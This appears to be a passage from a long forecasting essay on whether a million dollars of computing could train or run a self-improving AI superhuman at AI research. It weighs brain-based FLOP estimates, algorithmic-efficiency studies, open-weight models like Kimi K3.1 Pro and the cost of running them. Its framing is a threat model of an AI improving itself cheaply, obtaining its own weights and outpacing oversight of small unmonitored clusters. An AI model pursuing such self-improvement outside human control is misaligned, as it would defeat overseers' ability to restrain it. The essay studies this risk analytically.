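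Cannell also argues that the real limit might be memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch numbers from its memory. A modern GPU can do about a thousand operations in the time it takes to fetch one number, so it works efficiently only if it uses each number many times. A single simulated brain would use each synapse only once per step. He calculates that running it in real time would require fetching 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10¹², so the simulation would need about 100 of them.

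The same limit applies to training. A million dollars buys about 1.3 × 10⁹ seconds on an H100, which fetches roughly 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, for a total of 4 × 10²¹ bytes. A billion seconds (about 30 years) of simulated life at 10¹⁴ bytes per second would need 10²³ bytes, about 25 times as many. Running several copies of the AI side by side would reduce the shortfall, because the chip could fetch each number once and use it for all of them. In the best case, 25 copies would close the gap. Each would live for about 15 months and share what it learned with the others, but nobody knows whether this can replace a single 30-year life.

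Byrnes replies that programmers needn't copy the brain's wiring. Neurons in the cortex form small columns of about 100, and a program could replace each column with the calculation that column performs. He also estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, needs about a tenth as many operations as the brain's language areas for a similar amount of thinking. By Cannell's own figures, the two are roughly equal, which still suggests that a dense network can do some of the brain's work without a thousandfold penalty.

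The comparison is less favourable to Byrnes for training. Cannell estimates that the language areas use at most about 10²² FLOP over a human lifetime. OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ to train GPT-3, at least thirty times as much, on nearly a thousand times as much text, and GPT-3 was still worse at reasoning than an adult human. This is a rare case in which a brain estimate can be compared with an actual training run, but it doesn't show what a better algorithm would need.

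### A childhood for a million dollars

Thirty years is 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10⁹. The following table compares each rate, multiplied by 10⁹ seconds, with the budget of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It also includes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's estimate for a human-level AI. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra set it at ten times the figure for the brain because engineered systems tend to be less efficient than natural ones.

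| FLOP/s | Basis | FLOP for 30 years | What a million dollars covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | lowest product of Carlsmith's inputs | 10²² | 50 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes | 10²³ | 5 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁵ | Cotra's figure for the brain itself | 10²⁴ | half a lifetime |
| 10¹⁶ | Cotra's figure for AI; Cannell's lower figure | 10²⁵ | a twentieth of a lifetime |
| 10¹⁷ | highest product of Carlsmith's inputs; Cannell's higher figure | 10²⁶ | 1/200 of a lifetime |
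| 3 × 10¹⁷ | Metaculus median | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1/600 of a lifetime |

The budget is therefore sufficient at 10¹⁴, too small by a factor of two at 10¹⁵, and too small by a factor of 200 at 10¹⁷. It lies near the middle of the credible range, so the brain comparison can't rule the scenario in or out. Critics who call a million dollars absurdly little are assuming one of the higher estimates, while people who call it obviously enough are relying on Byrnes's reading of the neuroscience, including his preference for counting the brain's actual signals rather than the operations a GPU would need to reproduce them.

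Multiplying by a lifetime also assumes that the AI learns as the brain does, from about as much experience as a person has. Byrnes points out that raising a child to become a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of that engineer's work. The analyst Holden Karnofsky put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. One year at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so 20 years of childhood would take 6 × 10²². With a ratio of 300 million, training would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, two million times what a million dollars would buy. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference and thinks the brain and the AI Karnofsky had in mind simply use different kinds of algorithm.

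### From human level to superhuman

A simulated von Neumann would match one of the best human minds, but not necessarily exceed it. *Foom & Doom 1* lists several ways to go further, such as adding neurons, running the program faster and making copies that share what they learn. Extra speed or copies could make the simulation superhuman in AI research without improving the quality of each thought, but would add to the running costs.

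Better individual minds might not need much more computation to train. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* points out that Einstein became much better at forming a deep understanding of physics than an ordinary physics professor without three times the training computation. The variation among humans suggests that small changes to a design can have large effects, but it doesn't show which changes to make. Nobody knew in advance which of millions of children would have Einstein's ability.

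Game-playing programs suggest a higher estimate. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated from the training of DeepMind's Go programs that going from a skilled human level to far above the best human took perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computing. If that held for general intelligence and reaching a skilled human level took 10²³ FLOP, the superhuman system would need between 3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A million dollars would then buy only a sixth to a sixtieth of the computing needed, even with Byrnes's low figure for the brain.

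### What evolution contributed

A newborn's brain already has an overall structure, learning rules and drives fixed by evolution, and a lifetime calculation leaves out the computing it took to produce them. Cotra also estimated the computing done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* quotes her figure as 10⁴¹ FLOP and derives upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ from the energy that animals consumed. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives her figure as 10⁴⁵. Even the lowest of these figures is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times what a million dollars buys.

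Few people expect AI developers to repeat evolution. Natural selection acts on random changes and takes a generation to test each one, while researchers can reason about designs and study the brains that evolution produced. Byrnes thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error, but the budget covers only five full trials at 10²³ FLOP each. A search that needed a thousand would cost nearly $200 million at the October price. It could still be affordable if researchers could reliably tell from small, cheap models which designs would work at full size.

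Nobody knows the brain's algorithm, either. Byrnes describes dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and toy simulations with no practical use. The FLOP estimates don't account for this problem. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander notes that a Japanese supercomputer could already do 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ten times what Cotra thought a human-level AI would need to run, and asks why there weren't already ten AIs. Even a fast enough computer needs the right algorithm and training to produce a mind.

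There is little evidence for how much to correct for algorithms worse than the brain's, and Cotra's correction is largely a guess. *Open Thread 422* relays a comment by David Schneider-Joseph, who says that Cotra put AI designs at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or 300 times, worse than the brain. The figure was based partly on comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of the comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. Multiplying 10²³ FLOP by 300 gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sixty times the budget. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* calls the computing needed for general AI the hard part of such a forecast and says that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

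### A brain in a box

Byrnes builds a complete scenario on his low estimate in *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that language models will never become superintelligent, and that the danger comes from a future kind of AI that learns as the brain does. He believes intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet found, and that language models make up for lacking it with huge amounts of computing and engineering. He expects the new kind of AI to need about a thousandth of the training computation that developers used for language models in 2022, so his guess of a single gaming GPU covers training from scratch as well as running the result.

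In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to finish a training run in a couple of weeks on about ten H100s. At $2.74 an hour per H100, two weeks would cost about $9,200, so a million dollars would pay for more than a hundred attempts. Each run would provide only 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a twentieth of the lifetime figure at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The scenario therefore works only if matching the brain takes much less computation than what he calls his conservative limit, or if the AI can learn from much less experience than a person. Byrnes expects both to reduce the computation needed, but he doesn't derive by how much.

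He also expects that getting from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent one will take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years. His estimate starts only once the new method is doing something that language models can't, and he expects most of the difficulty to come before then. An AI starting with a million dollars today would still have to do that earlier work. In 2025 he guessed that the new kind of AI was "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

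He expects such a short final stretch because language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, so they become useful long before they understand much. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did in chess, and might look useless until it was nearly finished. If it could reach human level that way, he sees no reason for it to stop there.

One critic in the post's comments expects a more gradual rise. Early versions of the new method would be inefficient, and companies with large data centres would get useful results from them long before anyone could on a gaming PC. More than a year before a gaming GPU could produce a superintelligence, somebody would have used a much larger cluster to train a system that automated big parts of AI research. Programs also took many years to go from amateur to champion level in chess and Go.

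Another objection is that evolution keeps only changes that help immediately, so the brain's tricks must have been useful one at a time, and AI developers should see similar partial benefits. Byrnes answers that partial versions might work without doing anything language models can't already do, so nobody would notice them. A commenter who agrees with Byrnes compares the problem to rebuilding a steam engine from its parts. Engineers improved the engine step by step, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

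### Would someone have found it already?

One objection is that nobody has found a way to produce superintelligence on a gaming PC, even though AI has attracted enormous investment and such a method would be worth a fortune. Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano and partly agrees with it, accepting that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that people could have made years earlier.

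He offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat in 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize. Nobody had claimed the prize, but that didn't show the proof must be long and complicated, since many proofs are elegant once found. His main reply is that the brain's cortex runs some learning algorithm that no one has worked out, so at least one important discovery remains.

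The exceptions are weak support. Nobody spent billions of dollars trying to put wheels on suitcases, and physicists produced a chain reaction within a few years of discovering nuclear fission. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman cites a project that collected historical data on technological jumps. Nuclear weapons were an extreme case even in that data, and measured progress in software had been quite continuous. The argument from the cortex is stronger, but it shows only that the algorithm exists, not that it is simple, that it runs well on GPUs or that anyone will find it soon.

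Cannell doubts that anything so different is left to find. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that similar solutions evolved in many separate lineages and that AI researchers have since rediscovered them as neural networks. A commenter on Byrnes's post adds that several rival designs have matched the transformer, the standard design for language models, without clearly beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. In February 2026, Alexander also found no shift to a new kind of AI since Cotra's 2020 forecast. These observations count against Byrnes, though they mostly concern designs that learn in much the same way.

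The harder people have looked for such a method, the more their failure to find one should lower its probability. Suppose a judge begins with even odds that today's researchers could find one. If researchers who could find one would have had an 80 per cent chance of doing so by now, their failure lowers the judge's estimate from 50 per cent to 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17 per cent. If that chance were only 30 per cent, the estimate would fall to about 41 per cent.

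The higher chance of success fits Byrnes's statement that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. The lower one fits the fact that most recent AI spending has gone to language models, and that full-sized experiments have only recently become cheap. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that the computing in a human lifetime is roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $200,000 in 2025, and expected the price to fall to $30,000 within five years. At the October 2026 price and 40 per cent utilisation, the same computing costs about $570,000, which a well-funded university group could afford once but probably not ten times.

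## Estimating the need from the cost of today's models

Another way to estimate the need is to start from an existing AI model and compare the computing it took with the 5 × 10²³ FLOP that a million dollars buys. The next step is to estimate how fast better methods are reducing the computing needed for the same capability. This approach avoids guesses about neurons, but it requires a fair idea of how much computing the model took.

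### The gap to known models

Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, so outside analysts estimate it from the model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Their estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. The Grok 4 figure appears to be the largest published for a single model. At the October rental price, the same computing would cost roughly $38 million for GPT-4 and $950 million for Grok 4, or about 40 and 1,000 times the million-dollar budget.

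No public estimate exists of the computing used to train the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the computing used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a model released a year after Grok 4 would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, or 5,000 times what the budget would buy. This may be too high, since models had recently improved without much growth in training computing, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

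Starting from Grok 4 may also overstate the gap. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later, and according to Epoch AI it performed about as well with a fifth of the computing. Measured from GPT-5, the gap is only 200-fold. An estimate of what a capability requires should start from the model that achieved it with the least computing, because developers can use more than necessary.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

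The well-known model closest to the budget is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export controls on China. That many hours would cost about $7.6 million at the October 2026 price of an H100. The widely quoted figure of about $6 million assumes roughly $2 an hour. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run comes to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times what the budget would buy.

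People soon compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending. In his *Written Testimony* to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen objected that the figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments that had taught DeepSeek how to do the final run. He said it also left out post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, although DeepSeek described its total as covering the full training. The head of SemiAnalysis had claimed in late 2024 that DeepSeek owned more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. If so, those chips could supply about 440 million GPU-hours a year, nearly 160 times what the final run took.

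Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, accepted in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost in some respects. In passages quoted in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he rejected comparing DeepSeek's cost with billions of dollars and said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model, cost a few tens of millions to train. Comparing single training runs therefore gives DeepSeek a cost advantage of perhaps four- or fivefold, instead of several hundredfold.

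For the million-dollar scenario, the omitted experiments matter more than the exact price of renting computers, because an AI that invents a new design for itself has no published recipe to copy.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

If one model needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some test score and a model released a year later reached it with 2.5 × 10²³, algorithmic efficiency rose fourfold in that year. The term is slightly misleading, because the saving can also come from better training data. To measure the trend, researchers need each model's release date, some score for its capability and the amount of computing used to train it. Developers often keep that amount secret, and tests become too easy within a year or two, so most estimates rest on little data.

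The most quoted rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, falling by a factor of about 3 a year. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, covering only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95 per cent range for the halving time as 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 1.8 to 6.4 a year. The statistical model assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any time. One of its makers now calls this clearly false, and a critic has argued that correcting it might cut the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

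Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a rate of about 6 a year. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then described each model with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The slope k is the gain in capability from extra computing, and b is the quality of the methods. The team estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in computing. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

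Small changes in k change the result a lot. The Llama 2 family gives k = 0.20 and a factor of 4 a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gives k = 0.12 and a factor of 20. A low k means extra computing adds little capability, so better methods have to explain more of the observed progress. Across the three families, the yearly factor ranges from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The highest of the well-known rates comes from Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, posted in December 2025, he picks a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. He finds the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training computing than any before, then draws a line through them.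 Repeating this for scores from 5 to 60 gives a median fall in the training computing needed of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

One or two models can distort such a line. Grok 3 was the first in Scher's data to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less computing. The line for that score therefore falls 30,000-fold a year, which nobody takes for real progress. Applied to Grok 4 and GPT-5, the same method turns a fivefold saving in one month into a yearly factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. When a critic suggested that two wasteful models were driving the results, Scher removed both. The weighted average fell to 44, but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure. Scher and the critic ended up with fairly close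 forecasts for one score over the following year. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in training computing and the critic about 13-fold, though the critic thought such test scores overstate real progress.

### Measurements from 2026

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separates the gains that all developers shared from those specific to one company or one model. The shared gains cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, a little over threefold a year. Differences between companies were larger, and even models from the same company could differ 40-fold in how efficiently they used computing. Someone who compares a carelessly built model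 with a carefully built one can easily mistake such a difference for progress over time.

A direct experiment produced a much lower rate. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author trained small models from scratch with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They measured how much computing each combination needed to reach the same score on a set of easy tests. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would cost about $19 at the October price.

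Better data alone saved a factor of 12, and better model designs alone saved a factor of 3.7. The total may be too low for today's large models because the experiment left out synthetic data (training text written by other models) and improvements that help only in bigger runs. It also used each year's representative public methods, which may not have been the best ones.

After going through the earlier studies, Epoch AI's reviewer guesses that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. This seems suspicious to him because DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at that rate it would be roughly a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different.

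*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three halving times of between six and eight months, but their agreement may be less convincing than it looks. One comes from the 2024 study of pre-training, and another from Amodei's guess of about a fourfold improvement a year. The third comes from the falling cost of running open-weight models, so it measures inference rather than training.

### How long the gap takes to close

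If the yearly gain stays constant, the time to close a gap is:

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

For Grok 4 at a gain of 3, this is ln(1,000) ÷ ln(3) = 6.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 6.3 years. The times in the table are measured from each model's release and assume that a million dollars keeps buying 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | GPT-4, 40-fold gap | Grok 4, 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
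| 1.57 | *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 8.2 years | 15.3 years |
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 | Scher, median | 1.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |

A million dollars would therefore pay for training a model as good as Grok 4 in early 2027 at the fastest rate, in late 2031 at a gain of 3 and around 2040 at the slowest. The rate matters far more than the starting figure. Starting from GPT-5 instead of Grok 4 brings the date forward by about a year and a half at a gain of 3, and by less at higher gains. The disagreement over the rate also affects policy. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of the gain from 3 to 60 and warns that continued progress would eventually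 allow dangerous training on small clusters that nobody monitors.

Cheaper chips would shorten these times. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year over the long run. That would raise a yearly gain of 3-fold to 4.5-fold and cut 6.3 years to 4.6. However, chip rents rose during 2026, which had the opposite effect.

GPT-4 gives a rough check on the table. It scored 21.5 on the index that Scher used. Based on eight record-setting models, the computing needed to score 20 fell by a factor of 8.6 a year between March 2023 and July 2025. By the end of that period, the trend line had fallen about 150-fold, to roughly 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or a quarter of the computing that a million dollars buys. The index may exaggerate the fall, because it includes tasks such as using software tools, which developers hardly trained for in early 2023. Even so, a million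 dollars could probably already train a model that matches GPT-4 on tests, but nobody considers GPT-4 superhuman in AI research.

### A cheaper copy of an old frontier

The calculation estimates when an existing capability will become affordable, but Grok 4 isn't superhuman at AI research. Even GPT-5.5, a later model, solved none of Epoch AI's Erdős problems. Training a superhuman AI researcher might take ten times as much computing as training Grok 4, or ten thousand times as much. Nobody can measure the difference until somebody trains such a model.

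Falling costs for old capabilities are also a poor guide to how fast the frontier advances. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models to the amount of computing used to train them. Training computing grew almost 5,000-fold from the best model of their first period to the best of their last, while the shared gain in efficiency was only 7.5-fold. Efficiency mattered more for modest models. The computing that a major developer needed for a low score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold over the same years, from about $240,000 to about $5,000 at the October price.

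Ho and colleagues attribute more of the progress to software. They estimate that better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale even if training computing stopped growing. The actual frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. On these figures, a project with a fixed amount of computing could still improve at a little over half the speed of the frontier. Because k is uncertain, Ho and colleagues put the fixed-computing rate anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year.

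In chess, whether hardware or software progress looks more important depends on the target level of play. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. With Stockfish 8, someone could have won the 1995 championship using about a fiftieth of the computing. Newer hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware progress looks much more important for that target. Software looks more important if the target is the 2015 standard of play. A 1995 program basically couldn't reach that level on any amount of hardware, so the saving from better software is too large to express as a number.

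Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* describes the same effect in image recognition, where better algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy but explain almost all of the gain when it is hard. Anyone who extends today's 3-fold or 16-fold rate to superhuman AI assumes that today's methods would eventually get there with enough computing. If they wouldn't, the right new method might make superhuman AI possible for the first time, perhaps cheaply. Byrnes expects this, and the trend in the cost of old capabilities is not evidence for or against it.

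### Gains that appear only in large runs

The estimates so far assume that a better method saves the same share of computing in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Together, the improvements cut the computing needed for these small runs by less than a factor of 10. Including published estimates for improvements the paper didn't test, such as better data, brought the total to less than 100. The 2024 study had estimated that algorithms contributed a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

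The team then compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that transformers replaced after 2017. The transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 at an easy performance target to 29 at a harder one. The researchers extended both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the computing needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing the computing between model size and data cuts it by a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any size cut it by another 2.6. The combined factor is about 3,360, most of it from the two changes whose value depends on the size of the run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the combined factor might be only 20.

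These totals are uncertain because the largest model in the comparison had only 29 million weights, and the trends are extrapolated to about a million times the 10¹⁶ FLOP at which the fits begin. A slightly different slope would change the result a lot. Still, the runs themselves show the growing advantage, which could explain why the 2024 study found such large gains when small experiments find so little.

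A million dollars buys about 40 times as much computing as the 2023 reference run, so the project could use the past gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, but it may miss future ones. Suppose that methods at the largest companies improve sixfold a year, but that a twofold share of this improvement appears only in runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The million-dollar project would then improve only threefold a year and take 6.3 years, instead of 3.9, to close a 1,000-fold gap.

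*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contains a more extreme model, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training computing to exploit them. With fixed computing, progress eventually stops, however good the algorithms become. The paper suggests that an AI improving itself on fixed computing might still keep getting better at small training runs, as university laboratories do today. Small experiments may also miss the most valuable ideas, because a method that helps only in large runs can look useless in a small one. AIs doing research might find ideas faster than people do, but they would have the same difficulty testing them.

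### Learning from larger models

The 50-fold saving that Mertens and colleagues report for modest models is much larger than the gains in the experiments. One likely reason is that developers of small models can learn from big ones. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capability of the language model BERT for 3 per cent of its training computing. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the computing used to train BERT.

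Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models, as far as public information allowed. Scher kept them because anyone training a new model can normally use the ones that exist. His choice is reasonable for estimating how soon a small project could match an old frontier model, but less suitable for a project that aims to surpass every existing system. A small model can't imitate a superhuman AI researcher before somebody has built one, and its developers would have to pay for whatever a larger model would otherwise have supplied.

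A model that costs less to train can cost more to use. Scher compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with its newer Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer model did better after about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training, which is a tenth of the older model's total and one and a half times what a million dollars buys. But it costs about as much per token and writes many more tokens before answering, so each answer costs more. Scher considers this a minor problem because most tasks still cost little. It could be a serious expense for a project that has to pay for thousands of research attempts out of the same million dollars.

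### Amodei's figure for superhuman AI

The best-known estimate for an AI beyond today's frontier comes from Amodei. He wrote in the January 2025 essay that making AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought this would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. His definition is close to superhuman capability in nearly all intellectual work, but it doesn't require surpassing the very best people.

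Even ten billion dollars is 10,000 times the budget. The chips can't be converted precisely into FLOP, because the quoted sentence omits how long they would run and how many would be used for training. If a million H100s trained one model for 90 days, they would do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 6,000 times what a million dollars buys.

Amodei knows firsthand what frontier training costs, but he was arguing for export controls on chips, and that argument is stronger if powerful AI needs a great many chips. He was also describing how the leading companies would get there first, which isn't necessarily the cheapest way. A fourfold gain each year, which is his own guess, would close a 10,000-fold gap in 6.6 years. If a ten-billion-dollar system arrived in 2027, a million-dollar version would follow in 2033 or 2034, provided the gains also work in small runs.

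## Starting from a model that someone else paid to train

According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its language model Kimi K2.5. That much computing would cost about $11 million at the October 2026 rental price, but Moonshot let anyone download the weights. If the self-improving AI starts as a model like this, the million dollars only has to pay for running and changing it.

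The AI could also start as a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. It would need access to its weights before it could modify them. Open-weight models avoid this problem but are usually less capable.

### The best models anyone can download

Moonshot released the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November 2026. The licence lets anyone use and modify the model, with extra conditions only for large commercial services, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks it first among open-weight models on the October version of its index. The table compares it with the two leading closed models. Moonshot reported all the scores except the index, and they are taken from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

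| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 46 | 58 | 57 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks using typed commands) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| PostTrain Bench (further training of other models) | 36.5 | 43.8 | 41.9 |
| HLE-Diamond (very hard expert questions) | 39.4 | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |

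Kimi almost matches Opus 5.5 on ordinary computer tasks but does far worse on scientific research. Someone who looked only at the scores on ordinary tasks would overestimate how well a model the project could download would do research.

The gap is also wider when developers haven't seen the test questions. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index and 12 points behind on the new one, which relies more on private questions. *How far behind are open models* likewise finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests may exaggerate it, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which don't always run them well.

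Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January. Its *Open-weight models* lists longer lags from the autumn: six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the shortest figure, reporting that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days.

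A lag of four to seven months means the best free model of November 2026 is roughly as capable as the closed models of the spring, such as GPT-5.5. None of those models was superhuman at AI research. But if a company built one that was, and the lag stayed the same, an equally capable model would be free to download within a year, and the million dollars would only have to pay to run it. That depends on companies continuing to release the weights of their best models.

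### What it costs to run a trillion-weight model

Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, describes an open-weight model with a trillion weights, from the French company Mistral. If each weight takes 8 bits, or one byte, the cost of running a model of this size is:

1. 10¹² weights × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes.
2. 1,000 ÷ 80 gigabytes per H100 = 12.5 chips, or 16 in practice, because servers usually hold eight.
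3. 16 chips × 8,760 hours in a year = about 140,000 GPU-hours.
4. 140,000 × $2.74 = about $384,000.

This leaves $616,000 for research, enough for about 225,000 GPU-hours or 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. At the advertised price of $3.53 per GPU-hour, the machine would cost $495,000 a year and leave $505,000 for research.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger, with 2.8 trillion weights. IT之家 puts the file at 5.6 terabytes with 16 bits per weight, or 1.4 terabytes with 4 bits. By the same calculation, the 16-bit version needs 72 chips and costs $1.7 million a year, while the 4-bit version needs 24 chips and costs $576,000. Storing the weights less precisely can make a model slightly worse, so the 4-bit version may not reach the full test scores.

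A computer running Kimi has to store all 2.8 trillion of its weights, although the model uses only about 104 billion for each token. Like most large open-weight models, Kimi is a "mixture of experts", which consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Different tokens use different experts, so the computer has to store them all. A hardware estimate that counts only the weights used for each token, which would fit on two H100s at 8 bits, will be far too low.

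### How many sessions the machine can serve

One machine can serve many sessions of the same model at once, and each session could work on a separate research task. However, adding sessions can reduce the machine's total output. CNews' *Nodul запустила DeepSeek V4.1 Flash на 2 видеокартах вместо 8* (2026) reports measurements by the Russian company Nodul, which ran a DeepSeek model with 552 billion weights on two H200s instead of the usual eight. With 20 sessions, the typical speed was 36.4 tokens per second in each, or about 730 in total. With 30 sessions, it was 20.1 in each, or about 600 in total.

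The speed of the chips' memory roughly limits how fast the trillion-weight model can generate text. Sixteen H100s can read about 4.8 × 10¹³ bytes per second in total, so reading all the weights once takes about a fiftieth of a second. When many sessions run together, they use nearly all the experts, so the machine has to read almost every weight to produce one more token for each session. That limits each session to about 48 tokens per second. Communication between chips and other delays might reduce this to 20.

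The sixteen chips have 280 gigabytes left to store the sessions' text. If each session needs 4 gigabytes, the machine can serve 70 sessions and produce 1,400 tokens per second, or 44 billion a year. The $384,000 rent comes to about $8.70 per million tokens. The number of sessions could easily be half or double that, depending on how much text each one has to store.

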